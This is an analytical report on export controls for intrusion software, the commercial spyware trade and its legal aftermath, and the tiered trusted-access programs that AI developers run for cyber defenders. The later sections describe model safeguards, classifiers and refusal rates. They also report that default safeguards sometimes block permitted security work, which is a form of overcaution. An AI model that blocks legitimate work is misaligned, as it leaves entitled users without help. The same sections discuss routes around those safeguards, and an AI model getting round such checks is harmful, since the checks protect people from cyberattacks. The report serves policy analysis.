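The best-documented case is from Japan. Pwn2Own is a series of hacking contests in which researchers break into phones, browsers and other products for prize money. HP sponsored the contests through its Zero Day Initiative, which bought the vulnerabilities and immediately passed the details to the products' makers. In September 2015, HP said it would not take part in that November's mobile contest in Tokyo. Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, called this the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording.

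Jewel Timpe, who managed threat research at HP, told Threatpost that the company had found no quick and easy way to license transfers during a live contest. She called the withdrawal a business and legal-risk decision and did not mention any refusal by the Japanese government. Ruiu said HP had spent a million dollars on legal advice, a figure Timpe would not confirm.

HP's withdrawal did not cancel the contest. Ruiu looked for other sponsors and ordered his own cage to isolate the phones' radio signals. HP still planned to take part in the next contest in Vancouver, and both Ruiu and Timpe found the Canadian rules much clearer than the Japanese ones. But before the March 2015 contest there, HP's initiative had told contestants to ask their lawyers whether their exploits needed export authorization, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* (2015).

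The case is good evidence that legal uncertainty can stop useful work, since a large company with lawyers chose to stay away. It also suggests that much of the harm depended on how each country applied the controls, because Canada and Japan had agreed to the same text.

McGuire also told the hearing that Symantec was holding up a product while its lawyers studied the differing national rules, and that other American companies were following legal advice to pull back from international research projects. She did not name the product or the companies in her oral testimony. Mulholland mentioned an American company that had left a research conference in Japan, apparently HP again.

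Van Diepen defended the controls, arguing that most Wassenaar members had applied them for over a year "without apparent controversy". Mulholland replied that those countries had no large security industry to harm, and Goodwin said that about 81 percent of the world's security companies were American. Neither side had studied the matter. Van Diepen said the administration still planned to ask the other governments about their experience, so his claim meant only that few complaints had reached him.

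The comments to BIS don't measure harm either, because BIS had invited people to describe bad effects, and those who expected some had the most reason to write. Kelly said there were 264 comments, while Representative John Ratcliffe, who was chairing, said there were more than 300. The comments are much better evidence of how specialists understood the wording, and their agreement on that matters a lot. Ganzer said that the reaction had surprised her department, but that many of the comments were accurate.

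The surprise came partly from how the government had taken advice. Wolf said that Commerce had shown the original idea to its industry advisers before the 2013 agreement and that they had not objected. McGuire replied that, to her knowledge, no cybersecurity company sat on the advisory groups at the time. She also understood that the advisers had seen different wording from the text Wassenaar adopted.

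### Those who wanted spyware controlled and the wording changed

Several critics still wanted export controls on spyware. Privacy International cited the Hacking Team documents, which had leaked that month and listed customers in about 45 countries, including Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan. It argued that a licensing system makes a secretive trade more visible and accountable even when the government refuses no licenses. Eva Galperin of EFF, one of the draft's sharpest opponents, told Hoffman (2016) that something should be done about spyware companies. She found the Wassenaar text less troubling than the American version.

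They mainly proposed judging exports by the customer as well as the software. Privacy International wanted BIS to require a license only if the exporter knew that a government might use the product to monitor people's devices for intelligence or law enforcement. It admitted this would be hard to enforce, but thought it workable because most spyware makers openly sell only to governments.

Anderson and the five organizations asked BIS to restore the mass-market exemption and to limit the technology control to government users and to military or police purposes. They also suggested that licensing officers read a product's brochures. A penetration-testing tool and a spyware console may contain similar code, but their makers advertise them differently and sell them at different trade shows.

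In some respects, these groups wanted stricter rules than BIS did. They opposed favorable treatment for exports to allied governments and wanted BIS to deny licenses by default for exports to any customer with a record of human rights abuse, in any country. They also wanted state-controlled telephone and internet companies to count as government users, because governments often spy through them.

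A test based on the customer answers most of the objections. A researcher who explains an exploit to a software maker isn't equipping a government to spy, and neither is a company that sends a testing tool to its own subsidiary. The test is weakest when a middleman buys for a government and lies about it, because it then depends on the seller detecting the lie. It doesn't cover criminals, whom its supporters meant to leave to other laws.

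The technology companies wanted to renegotiate the Wassenaar text. Mulholland argued that a better American rule would not help a foreign researcher reporting a flaw to VMware, because her own country's export law would decide whether she needed a license. He was right, and Privacy International had also recommended changing the wording of the Wassenaar list, so that researchers in every member country would know whether the controls applied to them. But Ganzer warned that any change would need the consent of all 41 members, most of which had already adopted the controls and reported no trouble. In late February 2016, according to Hoffman, the Obama administration decided to try to renegotiate the text.

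## What did the rewritten controls change, and did they curb the spyware trade?

The United States first tried to get the controls on intrusion software removed, an aim Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced in a March 2016 letter (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). That December, the American delegation failed to persuade the other 40 members even to narrow the wording. Lawmakers from both parties urged the Trump administration to keep trying, and in December 2017 the members agreed on a rewritten text.

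Security specialists Iain Mulholland and Katie Moussouris had joined the talks as technical experts in June 2016. Mulholland had testified against the controls at the House hearing. Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, described the work in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. Her example of the problem was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Defenders who take one down have to send each other the criminals' control software during the attack, and the 2013 text could have required a license each time it crossed a border.

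### Narrower entries and two exemptions

The members kept the definition of intrusion software and rewrote the entries that use it. The 2013 entries covered tools made to operate or communicate with intrusion software. The new ones cover tools for its "command and control", along with tools that generate or deliver it. A spyware console is still controlled because its operator uses it to give orders to infected phones. The sealed environments that antivirus companies use to watch malware run are probably no longer controlled, since they communicate with the malware but don't direct it. Penetration-testing frameworks are still controlled because they deliver exploits.

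A new note exempts software that only installs updates. The exemption applies only if the machine's owner or administrator has authorized the update and the updated program is not intrusion software or a controlled tool. This should cover most of the hot-patching that Bratus and colleagues worried about.

The change that mattered most to researchers exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the control on technology for developing intrusion software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) reproduces the definitions. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying, reporting or analyzing a vulnerability with the people or organizations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing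 with it.

Both exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. The researcher who found the overlong file name can explain her exploit to the maker of the hospital software. If she sends the same explanation to a friend abroad who is just curious, the exemption doesn't apply. Because the exemptions are in the Wassenaar text, they also help a foreign researcher who reports a flaw to an American company.

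Hinck doubted that the changes had fixed the broad definition of intrusion software, which might still cover legitimate tools unrelated to vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The definition did still cover commercial penetration testing tools, and the United States addressed this through a license exception.

### The American rule of 2021 and 2022

BIS took almost four years to put the new text into American law. It published an interim rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, and a final rule in May 2022. The Federal Register (2022) records 12 comments on the interim rule, compared with almost 300 on the 2015 draft. The drop suggests that most of the researchers and companies who had protested found the new version acceptable.

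Controlled items need a license for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. That makes the rule look nearly as strict as the old draft, but BIS also created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which removes the license requirement for most exports.

BIS expected the rule to lead to 170 additional license applications a year. At 29.6 minutes per application and $30 an hour, it put the total cost at $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, and BIS replied that nobody had supplied data to support the claim. The commenter was probably right, because the figure covers only the time needed to fill in the form. Symantec had told Congress that it spent six months preparing an application. The figure also leaves out the work of establishing that an export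 needs no license, which is the main burden of a rule with a wide exception.

### The exception as five questions

Bureau of Industry and Security published a flowchart for exporters. Together with the current regulation, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, it comes down to five questions:

1. What is the item? The controls cover tools that generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software, bulk internet surveillance systems, and related unpublished technology. They don't cover exploits, published material, or technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, so these need no exception. Products with working encryption and products for secret listening mostly stay under older rules.
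2. Where is it going? ACE is not available for embargoed or sanctioned countries.
3. Is the recipient a government user? If the government belongs to a country in BIS's Group D, ACE is generally not available, even for vulnerability disclosure.
4. If the recipient is private, what is the item for? In Group D countries that raise national security concerns or face an American arms embargo, ACE covers vulnerability disclosure and incident response. It also covers most exports to American companies' subsidiaries, banks, insurers and hospitals.
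5. What does the exporter know? ACE is not available if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator.

Group D includes China, Venezuela and Vietnam, but also friendlier places such as Israel and Taiwan, for which ACE makes small allowances. For example, an American company may send controlled tools to Taiwan's national incident response team to help it deal with an attack.

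BIS defined government users broadly in the final rule. The definition covers contractors acting for a government, state research institutes, and telephone and internet companies in which the state owns at least 25 percent of the voting shares. In 2015, human rights groups had asked for these companies to be included.

### A bug report to a foreign company

Suppose the researcher in Boston emails a software maker in Germany a full report, including her exploit and an explanation of how it gets past data execution prevention. The exploit has never been controlled. Her explanation is technology for developing intrusion software, but it isn't a controlled item here because she is sending it to the company that will fix the flaw, so she doesn't need ACE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirms that this holds even if the report will never become public, which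 settles the question EFF asked in 2015.

The answer would be the same if the maker were a private company in China. It would change if she also sent a program that builds a new exploit for each version of the product. That program is a controlled tool, not technology, so she would need ACE to send it. Under ACE, she could send it to a private Chinese company for vulnerability disclosure, but she would have to apply for a license to send it to a Chinese government agency.

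Several other cases that had troubled researchers also became easy to resolve. Companies can send testing tools to their foreign subsidiaries, and professors can discuss unpublished exploit research with most foreign students. BIS lists bug bounty organizers among the people who coordinate repairs. It also ruled that running testing software on a client's network from a US server is not an export.

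Some difficulties remain. Researchers who privately compare exploit techniques are not disclosing a vulnerability to anyone who can fix it, so they have to rely on the ACE license exception, which may not cover a colleague in China. In another example, from BIS, an American trains a partner company's incident response staff in a Group D country. The training is allowed, but the trainer needs a license if officials of that country's government attend. One commenter warned that having to check people's government connections would discourage work with foreign bug hunters. BIS kept the requirement because without it a government could get controlled tools through a contractor.

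### An exploit tool for a foreign police force

Suppose a police force in Vietnam wants to buy an American company's program that delivers exploits to phones and lets an operator send the phones commands. The program contains no encryption and isn't a listening device, so the older rules don't apply. The company still needs a license, because the program is a controlled tool and the police are government users in Group D.

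A police force in Germany passes the questions about destination and user. But the company knows that detectives will use the program on suspects' phones without the suspects' consent. The regulation refers only to permission from the owner, operator or administrator, not to court warrants, so on a plain reading the company needs a license for Germany too. BIS's flowchart describes the test more loosely as "unauthorized surveillance", so the company might argue that a warrant counts as authorization. If the German police wanted the program to test their own network, ACE would cover the sale.

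The knowledge test adds a condition about the system's owner, which the 2013 definition lacked. It is the best idea in the American rule, and a rule for AI models could borrow it. But it depends on honest answers, and exporters could easily have avoided its first version by building in encryption. Commercial hacking tools often encrypt their traffic, which moves them from ACE to the exception for encryption products, so BIS added the same test to that exception in the final rule.

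### What licensing did to Hacking Team and FinFisher

Export licensing has hurt individual spyware companies, but it has not curbed the trade as a whole. Nobody publishes sales figures for the industry, so the evidence consists of what became of known companies and the infections that researchers happen to find.

In 2016 the Italian government withdrew the general license that had let Hacking Team export its spyware outside the European Union, so the company had to apply for permission for each of those sales. The decision came months after someone leaked the company's emails and customer list, and officials probably would not have acted without that publicity. Hacking Team survived, and in 2019 a new owner took it over and renamed it Memento Labs.

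Export law played a larger part in FinFisher's end. Campaigners filed a criminal complaint in Germany after researchers found the company's spyware on a website aimed at the Turkish opposition. Munich prosecutors searched the company's premises in 2020. FinFisher became insolvent in 2022, and in 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with selling to Turkey without the required license. Such a sale might have been legal before the European Union adopted the Wassenaar entries. The license requirement gave prosecutors a crime to investigate, although researchers and campaigners had to bring it to their attention.

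In 2021 the European Union also changed its export regulation so that control no longer depends only on a product's technical features. National authorities can now demand a license for unlisted surveillance technology if a buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Exporters must report such a risk if they find it in their own checks. Human rights groups had asked the United States to adopt a similar test based on the customer. But the EU rule leaves the decision to national governments and covers only exports from the Union.

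That limit matters because several of the best-documented abuses took place inside the Union. For *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, Rijtano (2026) interviewed victims in Greece, Spain, Poland, Hungary and Italy. Krzysztof Brejza was running an opposition election campaign in Poland when the country's anti-corruption bureau had his phone infected with Pegasus, the spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group. He says the operators took 85,000 messages and that national television broadcast altered versions of them. The 2013 controls were written with Bahrain and Egypt in mind, and a licensing officer would have had little reason to refuse a sale to a member of the European Union.

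European governments have also done little to enforce the rules they have. In June 2023 the European Parliament called for better safeguards, independent investigations and a fund for victims' legal costs. Saskia Bricmont, who served on its inquiry committee, told Rijtano three years later that "nothing has been done". Sophie in 't Veld, who wrote the committee's report, said governments had seen no consequences for abuses or illegal exports and so had no reason to worry.

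### Blacklists and sanctions

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, on its Entity List. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains that this brought a presumption of denial for American exports to them. Unlike the Wassenaar controls, which apply to what spyware companies sell, this export control makes it harder for NSO to buy American technology. It doesn't decide who may buy Pegasus, because Israel licenses those sales.

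The listing was still in force in June 2026, and NSO was still in business. In September, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reported the first Pegasus infection of the year that Citizen Lab had confirmed by examining a device. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, called it part of the largest wave of spyware surveillance the country had seen. Six weeks later, with parliamentary elections approaching, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026) reported more confirmed and suspected targets, including a prosecutor and a university rector who supported protesters.

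A first confirmed case in September might mean that customers use Pegasus less than before, or that it has become harder to detect. The blacklist did not stop NSO from supplying a working product five years later. It may have kept the company smaller than it would otherwise have been, which would still be a success, but these cases aren't enough to show whether it did.

In 2024 the US Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa, the maker of a rival product called Predator, and on its founder, Tal Dilian. Sanctions reach further than the Entity List because they restrict a company's banking and its dealings with Americans. But a sanctions target has to be identifiable, and spyware companies are hard to trace. *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) described Intellexa as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024), a larger study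 from the same Atlantic Council research group, traced connections among 435 entities in 42 countries and found that vendors changed their names and moved between jurisdictions.

A spyware company can escape export licensing by moving more easily than it can escape sanctions. It needs a license only from the country it exports from, so it can look for a lenient country, while sanctions on its founder still apply when he moves abroad. Neither tool does much about money from inside the country that imposes it. Paragon, an Israeli company whose spyware turned up on Italian phones in 2025, later passed to an American investment fund, according to Rijtano.

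### Lawsuits and criminal trials

The longest-running American case against NSO began after its customers used WhatsApp to target about 1,400 people in 2019. In October 2025 a federal judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users again. She also ruled the jury's $167 million punitive damages award excessive and cut it to about $4 million, as Kovacs (2025) reported in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. The original award might have put NSO out of business, but the company could probably afford the reduced one.

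The injunction has been hard to enforce. In June 2026, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced that it had blocked new phishing attempts linked to NSO, and it asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). The judge refused in October. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that the evidence came from one Meta engineer, who had found 23 new accounts with signs that Meta associated with NSO's testing. The judge found this evidence too thin. Meta had declined to explain its detection methods in detail for fear of teaching spyware companies how to avoid them, and Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

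Criminal prosecutors can search offices and question staff, which gives them better evidence. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted Dilian and three other executives linked to Intellexa over the use of Predator. Rijtano calls it the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The charges concerned illegal access to computers, personal data and the secrecy of communications, not unlicensed exports. The sentences are suspended while the four appeal, and nobody has identified the people who ordered the surveillance. Polish prosecutors announced in December that they had charged nine people in connection with Pegasus.

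Victims may also be able to sue the governments that spied on them. In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Bahrain could not claim immunity from a suit by exiled dissidents over spyware used on British soil, according to *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States* (Pundyk, 2026). The ruling lets the case go forward but doesn't decide whether Bahrain is liable. Such suits put pressure on spyware buyers after a sale, while export licensing can do so only by refusing the sale in advance.

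Nearly all of these measures began with outside investigations. Officials, prosecutors and courts had something to act on only after researchers at Citizen Lab and Amnesty International examined infected phones and journalists traced the sellers. A license application could in theory reveal a bad sale before it harms anyone, but in the European and American cases the information mostly came after the harm, from victims' phones and leaked documents.

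### How much control the seller keeps

Spyware companies usually say that they can't see what their customers do. If that is true, a licensing officer has to judge the buyer before the sale and can't expect much help from the seller afterwards. Later evidence favors Anderson's view that customers keep depending on the seller. In December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had had full access to what the previous government collected with Pegasus. NSO has long denied having such access (Starks 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Tusk did not publish proof, but Amnesty International, which had analyzed NSO's internal documents, says that NSO runs the systems that deliver and relay the spyware, monitors customers' systems, and has to work closely with customers to keep Pegasus running. Amnesty had also found evidence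 that Intellexa could connect remotely to its customers' systems.

If Amnesty is right, a seller can cut off a customer who spies on journalists, and a government could require sellers to do so as a condition of the export license. Controls would then also apply after the sale, when the Wassenaar system is weakest.

The Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort led by Britain and France, is moving in that direction without the force of law. In 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for governments. On November 11, 2026, fourteen governments adopted guidelines for commercial hacking companies (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. The guidelines carry no penalties, so any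 pressure to comply has to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export.

Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that the United States backs the guidelines, but human rights groups say they fall short. In *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, Amirfar (2026) argues for a binding and enforceable framework instead. That would need agreement from governments that use spyware themselves. In 't Veld says national governments refused to cooperate with the European Parliament's inquiry, saying the matter was one of national security.

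## How do trusted-access programs for AI models work?

A trusted-access program gives verified users AI capabilities or permissions that the developer withholds from the public. OpenAI's program is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is called the Cyber Verification Program. Both took their present form in the second half of 2026. Under the Pall Mall guidelines, commercial hacking companies should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards and cut off customers who seriously misuse their tools. AI developers who host their models are better placed to do this than hacking companies are.

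### How much to restrict a model

In *Asymmetry by Design*, Ee and colleagues describe three approaches for developers. The first, "promote access", is to make a model widely available by publishing it or helping defenders adopt it, which suits models that add little to what attackers can already get. The second, "manage access", is to give different users different amounts of the model's capability. The third, "deny by default", is to give the model only to a few selected defenders. Ee and colleagues reserve this for extreme cases, such as a system that would give a criminal gang the abilities of a state, or one that exploits flaws so fast that coordinated disclosure stops working.

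A deny-by-default policy is still meant to benefit defenders. The model's owner could keep the model in-house and use it to run penetration tests for other organizations, or release a weaker tool derived from it.

To choose an approach, a developer first measures the model's cyber skill. Ee and colleagues use skill as a stand-in for real-world risk, which is hard to measure because it depends on how easily attackers could adopt the model, what resources attackers and defenders have, and how much damage an attack would do. They use a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Level 0 means no cyber skill, level 2 matches an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience, level 4 an expert and level 6 a well-resourced state. The developer scores each area of cyber work separately, and the highest score becomes the model's overall level. This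 makes sense for skills attackers can use, because they would use the model for whatever it does best, but it seems too strict when the highest score is for a mainly defensive skill, such as detecting intruders.

The developer then sets a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source code, and looks for defenders who can help reach it. Ee and colleagues rate defenders by how securely they can use the model and by how much depends on them. They also match the capability to the defender's role, since a model that finds unknown flaws is more useful to a software maker than to a power company's incident response team. After that, the developer chooses one of the three approaches and works out the organizational and technical details.

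One sample scheme for managed access has three tiers. Makers of operating systems and security products get the full model with minimal safeguards, and could even use it to automate clearly malicious operations. Startups, smaller security vendors and independent researchers can get proof-of-concept exploits, but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else gets a model with safeguards against dual-use work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs look broadly similar but are stricter with independent researchers.

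### What the public models refuse

Safeguards on a public model, including separate filters called classifiers, are meant to stop misuse by people the developer knows nothing about. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone can use the company's public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts, but the safeguards may block a user who tries to confirm that an exploit works or run a penetration test.

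According to Cycode, a security company that joined the program, Anthropic blocks all users from doing work with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. It also blocks dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but can lift that block for verified users.

OpenAI can also make the safeguards stricter for particular people. It trained its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, which in effect puts them in a tier below the general public.

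Default safeguards slow honest users down when they block legitimate work. Approval for a trusted-access program reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic warns members of its program that the classifiers may still block permitted work while it refines them.

### Checking who is asking

An individual who applies to Anthropic for trusted access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization provides its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also verifies the identity of individuals, who must be at least 18 and on a paid plan.

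Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, and they help the developer trace a user who carries out an attack. They reveal little about intent, since a criminal can have a valid passport. Users also give up some privacy, which matters to researchers who work under a pseudonym.

For offensive work, Anthropic also asks for evidence of an applicant's record. An established penetration-testing firm needs one item from a short list, such as an accreditation, full membership in an international forum of incident response teams, or recent credit for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalog. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and proof of recent client work. A company's in-house team must document its security program and confirm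 that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

The CVE credit is the weakest of these proofs because AI models that are good at finding flaws have probably made it much easier to earn, including for someone who plans to misuse the access. Anthropic says meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers can still turn down a firm whose only evidence is a single credit.

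Anthropic also looks at whom the applicant works for. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the capabilities. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force an organization to hand over its access. Human rights groups asked BIS in 2015 to pay similar attention to the customer. A company can apply such a test without defining it legally, which makes the test flexible but leaves applicants less sure whether they will get access.

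### What approval unlocks

A developer can relax the safeguards on its general models for approved users or train a separate model for security work. OpenAI does both. Its Daybreak Blue tier, for defensive work, reduces refusals on some general models. Its Daybreak Red tier, for authorized penetration testing and exploit development, reduces refusals on more models and adds specialized ones.

OpenAI measured how often its models responded to requests for advanced cyber work, such as chaining exploits together, getting past a login and gaining extra privileges on a machine. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 percent of these requests in its public version and 2 percent for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Red members can use, responded to 95 percent. The previous specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3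 percent, according to SecurityBrief UK.

These figures mainly measure how often the models help, not how good their exploits are. On this kind of request, approval for Blue makes almost no difference. Blue may still be worth having, since its members mostly want help with tasks like malware analysis and patching, which this test doesn't cover. But bug hunters who join Blue for help with exploits will probably be disappointed.

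A specialized model can be worse at some tasks. In one of OpenAI's internal tests of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

Blue members also have to choose between the newest model and a less restricted one. They get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for them. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

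### Limits on where members can use it

Approval covers particular work on particular systems. Members of OpenAI's program may test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, attacks that knock a service offline and the mass destruction of data.

Neither company can easily confirm that a test is authorized. The developer relies largely on what the tester has declared and what her record of use suggests. Like the American rule on intrusion software, this approach depends on people answering honestly.

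Both companies also stop members from passing their access on to customers without further approval. Otherwise a criminal whom Anthropic would reject could buy the same help from an approved company. BIS likewise worried that contractors might obtain hacking tools for a government.

Anthropic distinguishes between three ways members can serve customers with the model. In a managed service, the member's own staff use the model and give the customer finished work, such as a report or repaired code. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. The third way is a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, and for constrained products that do defensive work, but not yet for the third type. Each service or product needs a separate application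 and approval.

An AI agent that works by itself for hours might also stray from the system it has permission to test into someone else's. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company tries to prevent this by training its newest specialized model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

### Login, records and withdrawal

A thief who steals a member's login gets the member's privileges without passing any of the checks, so both companies require stronger account security than most services do. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. The key resists phishing because it won't work on a fake copy of the login page. OpenAI also disables passwords and codes sent by text message. Users pay for the key themselves, and those who lose every sign-in method and their recovery keys may never get their accounts back.

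Software usually connects to a model using an API key, a long password stored in the software. People often leave these keys in code by mistake. Anthropic requires members to replace their keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, its lowest tier will also require phishing-resistant login and ban long-lived keys.

Higher tiers have stricter requirements. Penetration testers who want Anthropic's Red Team Access need background checks, employer-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Anthropic caps that tier at 75 users per organization, counting every administrator. An organization that exceeds the cap in Anthropic's developer console loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

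Even after approval, the extra permissions are usually off until someone turns them on. OpenAI's members enable Daybreak for chosen projects or users, and Anthropic's larger customers assign access to a workspace or a role. This keeps the permissions away from, for example, a customer-service chatbot that the same company runs. However, a newly approved analyst may still be blocked because her administrator hasn't finished the setup.

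Data retention helps the developer notice misuse that is only apparent across several requests. Someone might ask separately about a software flaw, a way to hide network traffic and a particular hospital. Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data unless they have an exemption. By default, it also requires that people be able to review what its automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support that review, so only exempt organizations can use the program there. Members who use the models through Google's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location.

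Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record, but an organization can arrange it separately. A GPT-6 Cyber project with zero data retention has to set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

Retaining conversations creates a serious risk for researchers. The conversations may describe zero-days, so a developer that keeps many members' records holds a collection of flaws that a spy agency would want to steal. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control, which would spread the risk across those organizations.

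Finally, the developer can withdraw access. Anthropic may, at its sole discretion, narrow or end a member's access if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it can remove members for serving customers without approval. Defenders therefore depend on one company's judgment. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

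OpenAI was preparing for more dangerous models by December 2025. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models improved from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into practice systems.

OpenAI's program for verified defenders began as Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can help analyze software without its source code, according to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*. OpenAI adopted the Daybreak name in May, and CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Anthropic's approach but still restricted. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June and introduced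 the Blue and Red tiers on August 10.

On November 5 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities in OpenAI's tests and produced working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same research software, produced working exploits for 166.

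That is more than a fivefold increase, but it compares a specialized model with an older general one. The gain over GPT-6 Cyber's direct predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, is still large for about three months. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a vulnerability it has been told about, the older model scored 32.1 percent and the new one 48.5 percent.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's cyber capability Critical under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to track dangerous capabilities and plan its response. It rated GPT-5.6 Cyber one step lower, at High. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only selected Red customers can use the new model at first, because of concern that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands. OpenAI plans to extend access to all Red customers.

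The rating alone doesn't determine who gets a model. OpenAI released Astra to the public even though it had reached the Critical threshold, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The public version performs defensive tasks, but OpenAI restricts access to some of its other cyber capabilities. Ee and colleagues had suggested that safeguards could make a very capable model suitable for wider release. OpenAI applied this idea with Astra, and its success depends on how well the safeguards work.

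### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic started with a much smaller group, giving selected organizations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing in April 2026. A separate verification program offered a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic extended the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5 to more defenders through security companies. It also created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

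On October 6 Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Defense Access is for security operations, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant in depth. Members of Glasswing moved to this tier and don't need new approval for current models.

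Since November 9, the newest version of Mythos has been Mythos 5.2. It is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The Cyber Verification Program adjusts only the cyber safeguards, based on the member's tier, so a penetration tester gets no extra help with biology.

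With this arrangement, Anthropic doesn't have to train a separate model for defenders, but anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards reaches the same underlying model that defenders use. Getting past Astra's safeguards, by contrast, doesn't give someone access to GPT-6 Cyber, which has had additional security training.

The two programs have become more alike. OpenAI, which favored wide access, now restricts one of its models to a select group, and Anthropic now accepts individuals into a program that includes Mythos. The table lists the main rules as of early December 2026.

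| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | General models with standard safeguards | Fable and other public models with standard safeguards |
| Defensive work | Blue: fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Defense Access: no default limit on users |
| Offensive work | Red: GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models including Astra | Red Team Access: up to 75 users |
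| Narrowest access | GPT-6 Cyber, for Red members with separate approval | Specialized Access: up to 25 users |
| Individuals | Can apply only for Blue | Can apply only for Defense Access |
| Records | Zero retention not included, but available separately | Retention required unless exempt |
| Serving customers | Through a partner program | Separate approval for each service or product |

### Three applicants

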